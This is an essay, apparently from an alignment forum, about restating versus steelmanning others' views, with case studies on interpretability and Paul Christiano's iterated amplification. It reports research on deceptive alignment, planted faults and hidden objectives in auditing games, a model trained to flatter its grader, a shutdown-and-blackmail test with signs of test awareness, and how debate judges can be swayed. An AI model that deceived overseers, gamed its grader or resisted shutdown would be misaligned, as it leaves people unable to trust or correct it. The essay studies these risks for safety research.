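In the comments on Davis's post *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, a reader asked how anyone could steelman ideas they did not understand. Davis conceded that someone who doesn't understand a view at all should say so instead of trying to improve it. But he thought that understanding was usually partial, and that people can often follow a text well enough to get something useful from it even if they could not have written it themselves.

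Another reader warned that a critic's improved version of an argument may be weaker than the version a proponent could give. Davis replied that people should steelman only when they think of a real improvement. The reader answered that a critic who has misunderstood the argument may sincerely believe they have thought of one, and gave the example of a person who holds a view for five reasons. The person leaves out one because it seems too obvious to mention, and two more because they are complicated and the post is already long. They express the remaining two imperfectly, and a critic slightly misreads both. The critic's improved version may then be weaker than the original two reasons, because the critic doesn't know what made them persuasive to someone who also had the other three.

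The reader seems to have the stronger argument in the case of alignment. Many arguments for research agendas appear in blog posts whose audiences already share many assumptions, so an outsider is likely to miss some of the reasons. The outsider cannot notice the omission by rereading the post, but a proponent can point it out immediately.

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, offered another defense of steelmanning in a comment on Bensinger's post. He wrote that a philosopher who attacks a bad argument should notice if there is a similar one that is good, because readers mainly want to know whether the conclusion is true. Bensinger agreed that anyone assessing a claim should consider the strong arguments on both sides, whoever made them. He was worried about a different habit, also called steelmanning, of replacing the claim itself with a more plausible one. He thought this interfered most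 with understanding people whose background beliefs were very unfamiliar.

Demski thought that replacing the claim was usually fine, because people state their claims loosely and often accept a correction. He described arguing for more than an hour with a religious person about whether free will is compatible with determinism. The other person finally said that Demski had to be right in some sense, since God knows the future, and that they mainly objected to his wording. Demski thought they would have found common ground much sooner if the other person had translated his view into religious terms. But it might have worked just as well if the other person had tried early on to restate his view and let him correct it.

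Demski also mentioned a discussion in which he could pass the other person's test fairly well but could not steelman them, and he thought this prevented him from understanding them. This is a more serious problem for Bensinger. People can reproduce every step of an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, and a proponent who checks the steps will not notice. But it is hard to know what Demski's difficulty shows, because he may have been missing something, or the argument may have had no convincing version.

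### Style, group membership and borrowed answers

One of Bensinger's readers shared his aim of understanding opponents but thought that a Turing test was the wrong way to describe it. The reader pointed out that contests such as Libresco's ask people to pretend, reward them for capturing a style, and have them portray a member of a group rather than set out one person's views. Unlike an acceptance test, such a contest could let a writer convince every judge with an invented, typical interpretability researcher and still be wrong about why any particular researcher does the work.

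In 2014, Smith had raised a different objection. He argued that an ideology has a limited stock of questions and answers, which an impostor can memorise. He imagined taking the test as an Austrian economist (a member of a free-market school that derives its theory from the axiom that humans act). When asked why anyone must accept the axiom, he copied an answer from the website of the Mises Institute, which promotes the school. He said the answer made no sense to him, but he could reword it and would probably pass. Bensinger's version is less vulnerable to this because a proponent can ask a follow-up question, but Smith's example is still a reason not to give much credit for rewording a proponent's own text.

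Smith also observed that people rarely hold the test and usually just tell opponents that they couldn't pass it. He thought people who did this were asking for an unfair advantage, because they wanted opponents to adopt their terminology and premises before the argument started. An agent-foundations researcher could misuse the test this way by refusing to listen to critics until they accepted that trial and error cannot make powerful AI safe. But a critic can state that premise accurately while rejecting it. Smith's remedy was for people to argue on their own terms. He later rejected steelmanning as well, so he belongs to neither side of this dispute.

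### A critic of interpretability

A dispute about interpretability shows the uses of both restating an argument and improving it. *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, lists 19 arguments he had heard for how the work could reduce the risk from AI. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) quoted several of them and rejected most of the list, then gave what he considered the best reason for the work.

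One of Nanda's arguments was, roughly, that researchers might catch a deceptive model by examining scattered parts of it, even if they never understand the whole, so interpretability work could be useful even if it turns out to be harder than Nanda hopes. Charbel-Raphaël replied that working out what one small part of a model does would not show whether the model was deceptive. He added that a model might have no thoughts about deception to find until it had an opportunity to deceive, and that researchers would probably discover deception more easily by prompting the model.

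His best reason for interpretability research was outreach, because it attracts technically minded people to alignment and can show the public how little anyone understands these systems. He presented this as his own view, not as a summary of Nanda's.

The restatement represents Nanda's view more accurately. It shows that spot checks were partly a fallback, so refuting them does not refute Nanda's main hopes for the field. The outreach argument would mislead a reader who took it for Nanda's view, because it suggests that interpretability researchers would be satisfied with good demonstrations and a supply of recruits.

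The outreach argument was more useful for Charbel-Raphaël's own decisions. Someone who thinks interpretability is valuable mainly because it attracts people should teach it and do their research on something else. Charbel-Raphaël puts interpretability early in his courses to catch students' attention, but he wrote that he already had enough material for ten hours of classes and needed no more. He thought most of the people interpretability attracted should work on other problems. He later co-founded the French Center for AI Safety, which he described as a change from his earlier work. He could make all of these choices without Nanda agreeing with the outreach argument.

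However, proponents might have had better reasons than the best one Charbel-Raphaël could think of. Two people gave theirs in reply to his post. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, argued that major discoveries have uses nobody can foresee, and that interpretability was the best available route to a principled understanding of how neural networks learn. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind hoped interpretability would produce new tools for other alignment methods, such as a way for AI debaters to criticise each other's internal reasoning. Shah added that he would not be doing basic interpretability research if principled understanding were his goal. A restatement that satisfied Ngo would therefore have misstated Shah's reasons.

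In a later review of his post, Charbel-Raphaël admitted that he had dismissed the value of understanding models better and that calling the detection of deception "out of reach" had been a little too strong. He mainly credited new research results for his more favourable view of interpretability, so it is unclear how much the replies influenced him. He still leaned towards outreach as the best reason for interpretability research, with some doubts.

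A defender of interpretability then steelmanned Charbel-Raphaël's post. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* condenses it into three general objections, each meant to be strong, and answers them. One objection is that listing every feature of a model (every pattern inside it that represents something) and checking the list for dangerous ones would be too difficult and expensive. The defender replies that this may be unnecessary. If only a few high-level behaviours are active at each word a model produces, researchers could perhaps check those for deception cheaply.

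Charbel-Raphaël's main objection to listing features was that no feature is dangerous in itself; he ranked cost lower. A feature that responds to guns may mean only that the model can recognise a gun, and a model may represent lying without being about to lie. The condensed version leaves this objection out, and the defender's reply does not explain how researchers would tell such cases from dangerous ones. The defender set out to show only that some basic interpretability research is worth doing, and says the replies don't show that it matters more than political coordination, testing models from the outside or agent foundations. A researcher choosing between those options would still need an answer to Charbel-Raphaël's main objection.

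## Evan Hubinger restates Chris Olah's case for interpretability, 2019

In November 2019, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger published *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, which describes how Chris Olah, who then led OpenAI's interpretability team, Clarity, thought interpretability work could make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safer. Olah had published very little on the subject himself. The post clearly passed an acceptance test, as Olah commented under it that it was "a pretty accurate description of my present views".

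In *What I'll be doing at MIRI* (2019), Hubinger wrote that he was joining MIRI after an internship at OpenAI with Paul Christiano, who was developing a way to oversee powerful AI. His résumé gives November 2019 as his start date at MIRI. He worked on inner alignment, which means making sure that a trained model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it will also behave well where nobody can check. His agenda therefore differed from Olah's but did not oppose it, and he hoped to use interpretability tools in his own plans. That probably made Olah's case easier for him to restate than a view he thought was wrong.

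Hubinger described taking another researcher's view as putting on a hat. He often compared how an idea looked in his "Paul Christiano hat" with how it looked in his hat for Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, and he wanted to give readers an Olah hat. The post came out of "lots of back-and-forth" with Olah, and Hubinger warned at the start that everything in it was his own interpretation. Olah had plenty of chances to correct him before publication, so the post doesn't show how well Hubinger could have stated the case unaided.

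### Four routes to safety

Hubinger listed four ways interpretability might help, in Olah's order of importance. The first was auditing. Before releasing a model, developers would use interpretability tools to find out what it had learned, and if they found something dangerous, they could discard it and train another. Olah called this a "mulligan", a golf term for a free second attempt. Regular checks during development could catch problems earlier.

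Olah's team played an "auditing game" to measure progress. One researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher, given only the altered network, has to use interpretability tools to work out what changed, without looking at the pictures it gets wrong. Olah hoped that people who could reliably find planted faults would also become better at finding faults that nobody had planted.

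The second route was deliberate design. Engineers mostly improve networks by trying many changes and keeping those that score better on a benchmark. If they understood why a network worked, they could use that knowledge to design the next one and would know more about how it might fail. Olah also expected standards to change. People who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not worry about a bigger pile, but those who have seen a structural analysis will notice when a bridge lacks one.

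The third was feedback on a model's process. Trainers usually reward a model for its answers, but with good enough interpretability tools they could also reward or penalise the way it reached them. Olah and his co-authors had warned in an earlier article that this training might produce a model that looks right when examined with the tools but isn't.

The fourth was to use AI as a "microscope" instead of building agents, which are systems that act in the world. People would train a network only to predict data, look inside it to see what it had learned, and then decide for themselves what to do. Olah compared using Google Translate with having access to everything it has implicitly learned about languages. He thought microscopes would probably be less competitive than agents, so he was mostly betting on the other three routes. Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post about a year later, was also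 doubtful. Go players had learned a great deal from watching strong programs play, but Filan knew of nobody who had learned anything new about Go by looking inside one.

Olah accepted that this would probably also speed up AI progress. If understanding networks became the best way to improve them, progress would be faster, but engineers would be designing deliberately, and he expected that benefit to outweigh the harm. If other ways of improving networks worked better, the second route would fail, but there would be no acceleration to worry about and auditing would still be useful.

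### The predicted curve

None of this works unless people can understand large networks, and Hubinger wrote that Olah was unusual among safety researchers in believing they could. Olah compared the goal to reverse compilation, which turns a finished program back into code a person can read. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but it would be faithful to the network. His intuition was that people could do this if they were willing to inspect every neuron.

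Olah also drew a curve predicting how easy models would be to interpret as they became more powerful. It starts high because anyone can read the coefficients of a linear regression. It then falls because somewhat stronger models can't fully express the concepts they need and rely on confused ones, and it rises again as models become able to represent the same concepts cleanly. Olah's evidence was that InceptionV1, an image classifier, was easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expected the curve to peak at around human-level performance and then fall again as models began using concepts that were still crisp but alien to people. Interpretability would then be useful up to AGI, though perhaps not far past it.

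Image classifiers are a narrow basis for a prediction about AGI. Filan thought the strongest objection to the agenda was that people might never understand powerful systems, and that the post answered it with only this one argument. He added that a network could use simple concepts that are still hard to recover, just as neuroscientists struggle to find ordinary human concepts in the brain's wiring. He also wanted to know how often the auditors had won their game, which the post didn't report.

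### What Olah corrected and added

Olah's main correction was that anything new in these ideas came more from a community around Distill, the machine-learning journal he had founded, than from him. He wrote that Microscope AI, for example, owed a lot to Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen, and that Nick Cammarata had coined the term. Olah also warned that not everyone in this community would agree with him about safety, so he approved Hubinger's summary only as an account of his own views.

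Olah added that he expected interpretability to be useful well before it sped up AI, because trial and error was so hard to beat. For example, his team had found a cluster of neurons in InceptionV1 that detect three-dimensional curvature, which suggested that adding neurons there might help. Meanwhile, somebody else had added layers at random, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results. Olah said he would be more cautious if interpretability already seemed to be accelerating progress.

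He agreed it was reasonable to worry that methods developed on vision models would fail on models that were very large, used language or made plans. But he thought nobody in 2013 had expected researchers to understand vision models as well as they did by 2019, and that critics risked raising their standard for success after researchers had met it.

Olah then wrote that he was "probably more motivated by aesthetics than optimism". He had been obsessed with the insides of neural networks for almost seven years and found the partial answers beautiful. Hubinger's post gave no sign of this motive. Olah believed the arguments in the post, but they were apparently not his main reason for doing the work.

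Another reader, Ben Pace, noticed a different gap. He could not tell why Olah's team thought AI might go badly by default or where the largest risks came from. Olah could still call the post accurate because what it contained was right.

### Whose opinion was it?

Hubinger attributed most of the post's claims to Olah, with phrases such as "Chris thinks", but marked some opinions as his own. He wrote "in my opinion" before suggesting that the curve falls at the end only because Olah assumed a human was doing the interpreting. He thought an "amplified" overseer, roughly a person with a lot of help from AI, might keep up. He used "I see this as" to introduce a similar claim, that feedback on a model's process would make this kind of oversight easier.

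These markers make it clear to the judge which claims to assess. Olah could approve the account of his curve without agreeing that AI assistance would remove its final drop. Without the markers, his approval would have seemed to cover that second claim, which happened to favour Hubinger's own agenda. It would also have been harder to tell whether Hubinger knew where Olah's opinions stopped and his own began.

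Hubinger did not fully separate Olah's views from his own. He wrote that auditing could help as long as the AI was not trying to fool the tools, "via deceptive alignment, perhaps". Deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training in order to keep a different goal, was a subject of Hubinger's research that year. He did not make clear whether the caveat was his or Olah's. He also suggested using a Clarity method for comparing two networks in a training scheme he favoured. Olah's general approval doesn't show whether he had thought of either point or agreed with it. A later reviewer valued the post but found the genre "a weird intellectual ghostwriting".

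### What Hubinger did afterwards

Hubinger clearly used one idea from the post, the auditing game, in his own research. In August 2021 he published a proposal, originally written for the new alignment organisation Redwood Research, that quoted the 2019 description of the game. He wrote that progress on it was closer to what he cared about than any other goal in interpretability.

His version used language models and had three players. A judge specifies how a model should behave, and an attacker secretly changes the model so that it breaks the specification, perhaps by training it on false facts about capital cities. An auditor who can see inside the model, but doesn't know how the attacker changed it, then tries to describe the fault. Hubinger wanted researchers to play the game themselves and eventually train an AI to be the auditor. He also relaxed the original rules by letting the auditor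 run the model on test inputs, because he wanted to test whether interpretability tools were useful.

LessWrong's *AI Auditing* page lists this proposal alongside a 2025 Anthropic study whose authors include Olah and Hubinger. The researchers gave a language model a hidden objective, and three of the four teams that investigated the model found it. Hubinger described the training in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). The researchers trained the model on invented documents about an AI that flatters the system grading it, then trained it to show some of the traits in those documents. The model picked up the other traits without further training.

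The 2019 post may have had little to do with the 2025 study, which Hubinger and Olah could easily have worked on together without it. Olah's team was playing the auditing game before Hubinger wrote about it, and by 2025 he and Hubinger worked at the same company. Hubinger also had his own reason to want such a game, since he expected deceptive models to pass ordinary tests of their behaviour.

Hubinger has not used any of the likely occasions to say that the exercise changed his priorities. When he joined MIRI, he wrote that the move did not reflect any substantive change in his beliefs about AI safety. He wrote much the same in *Why I'm joining Anthropic* (2023), though he also praised the company's interpretability research as some of the best safety work anywhere. His 2025 essay thanks Olah, reproduces one of Olah's graphs and begins its list of necessary research with interpretability.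 Neither essay mentions the 2019 post. So there is good evidence that restating Olah's views affected Hubinger's work on the auditing game, but only weak evidence that it affected his work more broadly.

Hubinger seems to have kept his original opinion on one point. In 2025 he argued that overseeing a model's behaviour will get harder as models improve, but that there is no similar fundamental reason why overseeing its thinking should get harder. This is closer to his own aside in 2019 than to Olah's curve, which drops at the end.

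### Auditing games since 2019

Later experiments have tested whether interpretability tools help auditors, and whether success in a game carries over to behaviour that nobody planted.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring too much to users or being secretly loyal to a country, and to avoid admitting it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone, and 58.0% of the time with the most effective extra tool. That tool didn't look inside the model, but used another AI to write many different texts for the model to continue.

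Tools that read or altered the model's internals were less useful. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, but made almost no difference on some harder ones. This was the comparison Hubinger had wanted in 2021, and interpretability did poorly. A better investigator might narrow the gap. Sheshadri and colleagues used a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator, and found that it sometimes got useful evidence from a tool but failed to draw the right conclusion.

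Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviour that had arisen naturally. In 26 of 30 attempts, for example, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers a short program could return. When the researchers renamed the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. After collecting many such experiments, they asked an AI to predict whether a particular edit would change a model's behaviour. Some predictors saw only the transcript, while others could also use one of three interpretability tools that had helped in earlier auditing games.

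None of the tools improved the predictions, and this held for predictors from three companies. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other. This is evidence against Olah's hope that success in the game would carry over, but it isn't decisive, because predicting the effect of an edit is different from noticing that a model is deceptive. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded methods that change a model's internals, because these could come close to running the experiment instead of predicting it.

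Anthropic has nevertheless begun using interpretability in the way Olah ranked first. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the company audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release with natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's internal activity into English. In one test, the model learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. It refused to blackmail him and never mentioned that the situation might be a test, but the translation of its internal activity included the phrase "safety evaluation context". But these autoencoders were also among the three tools that failed to help in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment, so it is unclear how far auditors should rely on them.

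### Which parts went out of date

Olah approved the post as an account of his "present" views, but some of it was soon out of date. In 2019 he hoped to understand networks by inspecting their neurons one at a time. Three years later, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which Olah co-authored, reported that networks often pack many unrelated concepts into a single neuron and that this makes interpretability much harder. By then, he would probably have rejected the post's sentence about inspecting every neuron unless it included some way of separating the concepts first. According to *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), Olah has also said that a large fraction of what is in neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", which is hard to reconcile with turning a whole network into faithful, readable code.

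The third route needed a qualification by 2021, when Hubinger noted in his auditing proposal that Olah tended to favour using interpretability as an independent check on a model rather than as a training target. Olah may not have changed his mind, because the 2019 post had already ranked auditing higher and mentioned the danger of training a model to fool the tools. But a critic who relied on that post in 2021 could have attacked Olah for a plan he did not favour.

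Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind went further in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), announcing that it had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. The team was disappointed by its own and others' progress, and found that most existing techniques struggled with large models, long chains of reasoning and agents. It now recommends choosing a measurable task connected to safety and trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda supported this approach by citing Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model could tell that it was being tested, in which a simple method had worked better than complex ones.

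Nanda's team would probably reject the 2019 claim that enough effort will produce a complete account of a network, at least as a basis for choosing research. But it would probably accept the case for auditing. Its examples of good tasks include finding a model's hidden goal, which is essentially the auditing game, and predicting which prompt changes will stop an unwanted behaviour, which is close to what Karvonen and colleagues tested.

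Anthropic's interpretability team still has a broad aim, which Emmanuel Ameisen, one of its researchers, described in O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World* as basically to understand how models work. But he compared the work to biology, where researchers switch off a part to see what it does, and said people would not usually analyse a program that way. The 2019 analogy to reverse compilation therefore looks dated, although Olah was already hoping to recruit neuroscientists and biologists then.

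Deliberate design is still a commercial goal. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview with the head of the interpretability company Goodfire, presents interpretability as a way to turn AI development from "witchcraft" into intentional engineering. An investor's page is poor evidence that this will work, but it suggests that Goodfire would still accept most of what Hubinger wrote about the second route.

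In autumn 2026 Cammarata, who coined "microscope AI" and now works at Goodfire, defended some claims that had gone out of date, arguing that researchers had been wrong to give up on single neurons. *I Can See Everything* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his estimate that about 90% of the neuron "poles" his team audited in a language model called Qwen3-32B have one main function. Cammarata thinks a well-known neuron that seemed to respond to both cats and cars actually responds to a V shape. He also thinks bigger models learn narrower neurons that are easier to recognise, which resembles the rising part of Olah's curve. Several interpretability researchers were less impressed, and Mowshowitz concluded that the work was important but did not show that interpretability would soon be solved.

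Nanda and Cammarata would probably now disagree about whether Hubinger's post states the case for interpretability correctly. A researcher taking the same test today would have to choose whose case to restate, and could not rely on Olah's approval from 2019. Hubinger should still get credit for the claims that proponents have since abandoned, because Olah believed them when Hubinger wrote the post.

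## Outsiders restate Paul Christiano's plan for scalable oversight, 2018–2020

Many people found Paul Christiano's plan for scalable oversight hard to understand, and between 2018 and 2020 three outsiders publicly tried to explain or criticise it. Christiano responded to all three in writing. He endorsed Alex Zhu's *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* (2018), but only after Zhu fixed serious errors in earlier drafts. He agreed with much of Eliezer Yudkowsky's criticism of the plan in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), but not with Yudkowsky's account of Christiano's beliefs. He corrected many details in the first part of Chi Nguyen's *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020). All three writers could describe the procedure reasonably well, but Yudkowsky and Nguyen had more trouble explaining why Christiano expected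 it to work.

### How iterated amplification works

Christiano, then at OpenAI, called the plan iterated amplification. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed building up the training signal for hard tasks by combining solutions to easier ones.

Suppose a mayor wants to know whether to replace the town's ferry with a bridge. The mayor's AI assistant can answer only questions that would take a person about a minute, so the mayor makes ten copies of it. One copy finds out what the ferry costs to run, another what a similar bridge cost to build, another how many people cross each day, and so on, and the mayor puts the answers together. This step, called amplification, lets the mayor and the copies together handle questions that need about ten minutes' work.

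The group is slow and expensive, so developers have it answer many questions and train a new assistant to give the same answers on its own, a step called distillation. The new assistant is faster than the group but slightly worse, and can manage perhaps eight minutes' work. The mayor then makes ten copies of it, and the cycle repeats. If every round multiplied the amount of work the assistant could manage by eight, five rounds would take it from one minute to 8⁵ = 32,768 minutes, or about 546 hours. These numbers are only illustrative. Nguyen's general rule is that an assistant with ability *X* finishes a round with *X + a − d*, where *a* is the gain from amplification and *d* is the loss from distillation. A round is therefore useful only if *a* is larger than *d*.

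### What has to stay true in every round

Christiano hoped to argue for safety by induction. The first assistant is too limited to do anything dangerous that its overseer would miss, and if every round preserves safety, the last assistant is safe too.

For this to work, the mayor must be able to split the question. That is easy for a question about a bridge but harder for work that relies on intuition, such as translation. The group must also avoid doing harm that none of its members intended. Zhu imagines an operator who wants YouTube to earn more. One group of assistants decides to increase views, and another, which doesn't know why views matter, raises the total by counting each view three times. Finally, the new assistant must share the group's good intentions, and matching the group's answers during training doesn't prove that it does.

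Small failures could add up. If each round had a 99% chance of preserving safety, the chance of preserving it through 100 rounds would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Christiano's main hope was that the errors would shrink instead. He wanted assistants to be "corrigible", which roughly means that they keep people in control and ask when unsure what people would approve of. According to Zhu, Christiano's intuitions were that corrigibility is simple enough for an AI to learn and that a somewhat corrigible assistant will want to become more so.

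Christiano also relied on the group being stronger than the assistant it was training. The group would occasionally audit the assistant's reasoning in depth and severely punish any deception it found. If the group audited one answer in 100 and always caught deception, deceiving it would leave the assistant worse off on average as long as the penalty was more than 99 times the gain. If audits caught only half of the deceptions in the answers they covered, the penalty would have to be more than 199 times the gain, and no penalty would deter a kind of deception that audits never caught.

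Another safeguard was to combine several answers. If an assistant is right 80% of the time, a majority of three copies is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%. But this assumes the copies make mistakes independently, and copies of one model will often make the same mistake.

### What Christiano accepted

Zhu thought the plan was one of the most promising approaches to AI safety but had been very confused by it. Before publishing the FAQ, Zhu talked to other confused people and went back to Christiano many times. Yudkowsky commented that he didn't want to spend much effort arguing with the FAQ until he knew whether Christiano agreed with it. It now has a note saying that Christiano has no major disagreements and "endorses this as a reasonable representation of his views". Like Hubinger's post about Olah, the FAQ doesn't show how well its writer could have restated someone else's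 views without help.

Yudkowsky wrote his critique in March 2018 and published it in May with Christiano's replies inserted. He said that he did not claim he could pass Christiano's ideological Turing test and that he might be criticising a "straw misunderstanding". Christiano called the difficulties legitimate and largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of them, "though not his account of my current beliefs". Christiano, in turn, had no clear sense of why Yudkowsky thought the problems were so hard.

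Nguyen, who had no background in machine learning, computer science or AI safety, spent about four weeks on the text during a fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2019. Nguyen chose to risk being wrong rather than be vague, so that mistakes would be easy to find. Christiano reviewed between a third and a half of the text. Nguyen printed his comments word for word beside the original sentences and warned readers that he had not endorsed any of the text.

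Nguyen's text was the least polished of the three but is the best record of what an outsider gets wrong, because the FAQ doesn't list the errors Christiano caught. Rohin Shah wrote that the mistakes and corrections together were more useful to him than a corrected text would have been, because they showed what was probably a common misunderstanding.

### Misreadings that recurred

Several readers thought the plan depended on imitation. Yudkowsky considered exact imitation of humans its most interesting idea. He imagined asking an AI for a program that solves Rubik's cubes and getting one that also secretly transmits phone signals. Testing whether the program solves cubes would not reveal the transmissions. An exact copy of a decent person would not add a hidden function like this. But he objected that only an extremely powerful AI could copy a person exactly, and developers would first have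 to make that AI safe.

Christiano agreed with the objection but said he was not relying on exact imitation. He hoped that a smarter overseer with insight into the assistant's reasoning could spot the harmful extra, and that other methods would find situations where the assistant was likely to behave badly. Yudkowsky had partly noticed this, writing that Christiano's earlier answers did not sound like support for perfect imitation. Six weeks later, by the dates in GreaterWrong's index *Iterated Amplification*, Zhu published an FAQ that listed pure imitation as a common misconception. Zhu explained that imitation mainly gets the new assistant started, and that most of the safety is supposed to come from rewarding it for actions its overseers approve of and checking its reasoning.

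A comparison with Go probably encouraged the misconception. AlphaGo Zero improved by searching possible moves, training a network on the results, and using the better network to search again. This resembles amplification and distillation, and Yudkowsky reported that Christiano had offered AlphaGo as a model. Nguyen described the plan as a safe version of "self-play", in which a program learns by playing against itself. Christiano replied that it was not particularly related to self-play and that he wanted a safe version of deep learning in general. The comparison also leaves out the main safety problem, which Yudkowsky pointed out. An assistant advising on a bridge has no score to check its progress against, as a Go program does when it wins or loses.

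Yudkowsky's most detailed objection was that a system built from trustworthy parts might not be trustworthy. He imagined agents who each work for one day and can learn only algebra in that time. Together they might invent an advanced method for training neural networks, but none of them would understand it or know whether the system was using it for good or evil. He recognised that "an aggregate of aligned parts is aligned" was a straw version of Christiano's view, but could not tell what Christiano believed instead. Christiano answered that systems become misaligned when something in them optimises for the wrong result. He aimed to build weak agents that did not optimise for the wrong result, and then combine them without introducing such optimisation.

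Shah's newsletter shortened this reply to "there is no optimization pressure to be unaligned". A reader then accused Christiano of wilful blindness, and Christiano explained that he had stated a goal, not claimed to have reached it. Similarly, Zhu wrote that people often mistook Christiano's optimism about the agenda for a belief that he had solved alignment.

Nguyen also made the plan sound more ambitious than it was by writing that it aimed for an AI that makes no catastrophic mistakes. Christiano replied that the plan was meant only to prevent *intentional* catastrophic actions. An assistant that sincerely tried to help could still cause a disaster through incompetence. Nguyen imagined the ideal result as one system improving itself until it was as strong as possible. Christiano expected many narrower systems, and would count the plan a success if they were competitive with the best AI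 anyone else was making.

Other errors came from repeating what Christiano had once said, which shows that a critic can report a proponent's words accurately and still fail an acceptance test. Nguyen attributed to him the view that a corrigible AI must also be trying to do what its user wants, and he replied, "I don't really think this is true (though I may well have said it)". Yudkowsky spent several paragraphs on a scheme to train a million AI predictors and throw out the dishonest ones. Christiano had suggested it as one of three options and since become pessimistic about it.

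### The procedure and the reasons for it

Someone could describe every step of iterated amplification correctly and still think that Christiano trusted the group only because he trusted its members. Their objections would then address an argument he did not make.

Christiano's plan trains an assistant to take actions its overseer would approve of, and Nguyen gave two reasons why this might be safe. The first was that the assistant would have an incentive to learn more about the user's preferences, but Christiano said this wasn't quite how he thought about it. The second was that even a limited assistant could work out that people do not want to lose control, which Christiano called "the key thing".

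Christiano then added a reason that Nguyen had missed. Seeking approval might normally limit an AI, because its overseer could reject good plans without understanding them. But in iterated amplification the overseer is a person with a team of AI assistants, and is stronger than the AI in training, so the AI loses little by relying on the overseer's judgement of long-term consequences. A list of the steps would not explain why approval and the repeated cycle belong together.

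Christiano's cruxes are another check on whether a writer understood his reasons. He told Yudkowsky that he would largely accept defeat if it proved impossible to oversee an assistant's reasoning or to make it reliable. He also thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost totally doom the approach. Zhu's FAQ included another crux, that Christiano would be far more pessimistic if AI could not safely learn corrigibility or if corrigibility was not robust. Christiano did not consider the impossibility of exact imitation a crux, though Yudkowsky discussed it at length.

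A correct account of why the plan might be safe can still leave out why anyone should prioritise it. Christiano argued that most of its difficulties would also affect the alternatives, including agent foundations, which he thought mostly postponed them. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he also thought that work on amplification would probably help with other important problems even if amplification failed. A critic who proved that the cycle could not work would still have to answer this argument. Yudkowsky was much more pessimistic than Christiano about alignment but seems to have accepted a similar argument. He thought the plan did not work as it stood, but he recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use because ideas that squarely addressed even one difficulty were rare.

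### What happened to the writers' own work

The three texts and the discussions under them contain no evidence that restating Christiano's plan changed what the writers worked on. Zhu published a post about agent foundations within days of the FAQ, so explaining Christiano's agenda evidently did not end Zhu's interest in a rival one. Yudkowsky ended his critique with the same mixture of doubt and admiration that runs through it. Nguyen had meant to restructure and correct the document, but published it a year later without doing so.

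One reader of the FAQ wrote in a later review that it had made the whole agenda understandable for the first time and was a major reason they eventually came to work on it. Christiano had moved from OpenAI to the Alignment Research Center by December 2021, when Filan (2021) interviewed him, but there is no sign that the three restatements influenced the move.

### The case for scalable oversight in 2025 and 2026

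Much recent work on scalable oversight concerns debate between AI systems, which Zhu's FAQ mentioned only briefly. The judge of a debate can be a person or a weaker AI. Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites several experiments in which judges were less accurate under consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

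Debate seems to help people somewhat. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested human judges on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, selecting the judges so that about half began with a false belief. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with 50% for guessing, while consultancy made no significant difference. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, gave 65.3% accuracy.

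In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. When identical AI judges discussed a debate, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong one. This is a bad sign for amplification, which also relies on copies of one assistant working together. On panels of different models, minorities with the wrong answer switched more often.

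People are also vulnerable to rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories. In some debates, one side used tricks such as jargon, extra length or fallacies. The tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether it was right or wrong, though no single trick had a statistically significant effect. Liu and colleagues kept only the manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates may be less misleading.

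Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, give a more precise account of when debate works. One AI proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, another criticised it, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of the five combinations of models tested. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit. With only five combinations tested, this explanation is only a promising hypothesis.

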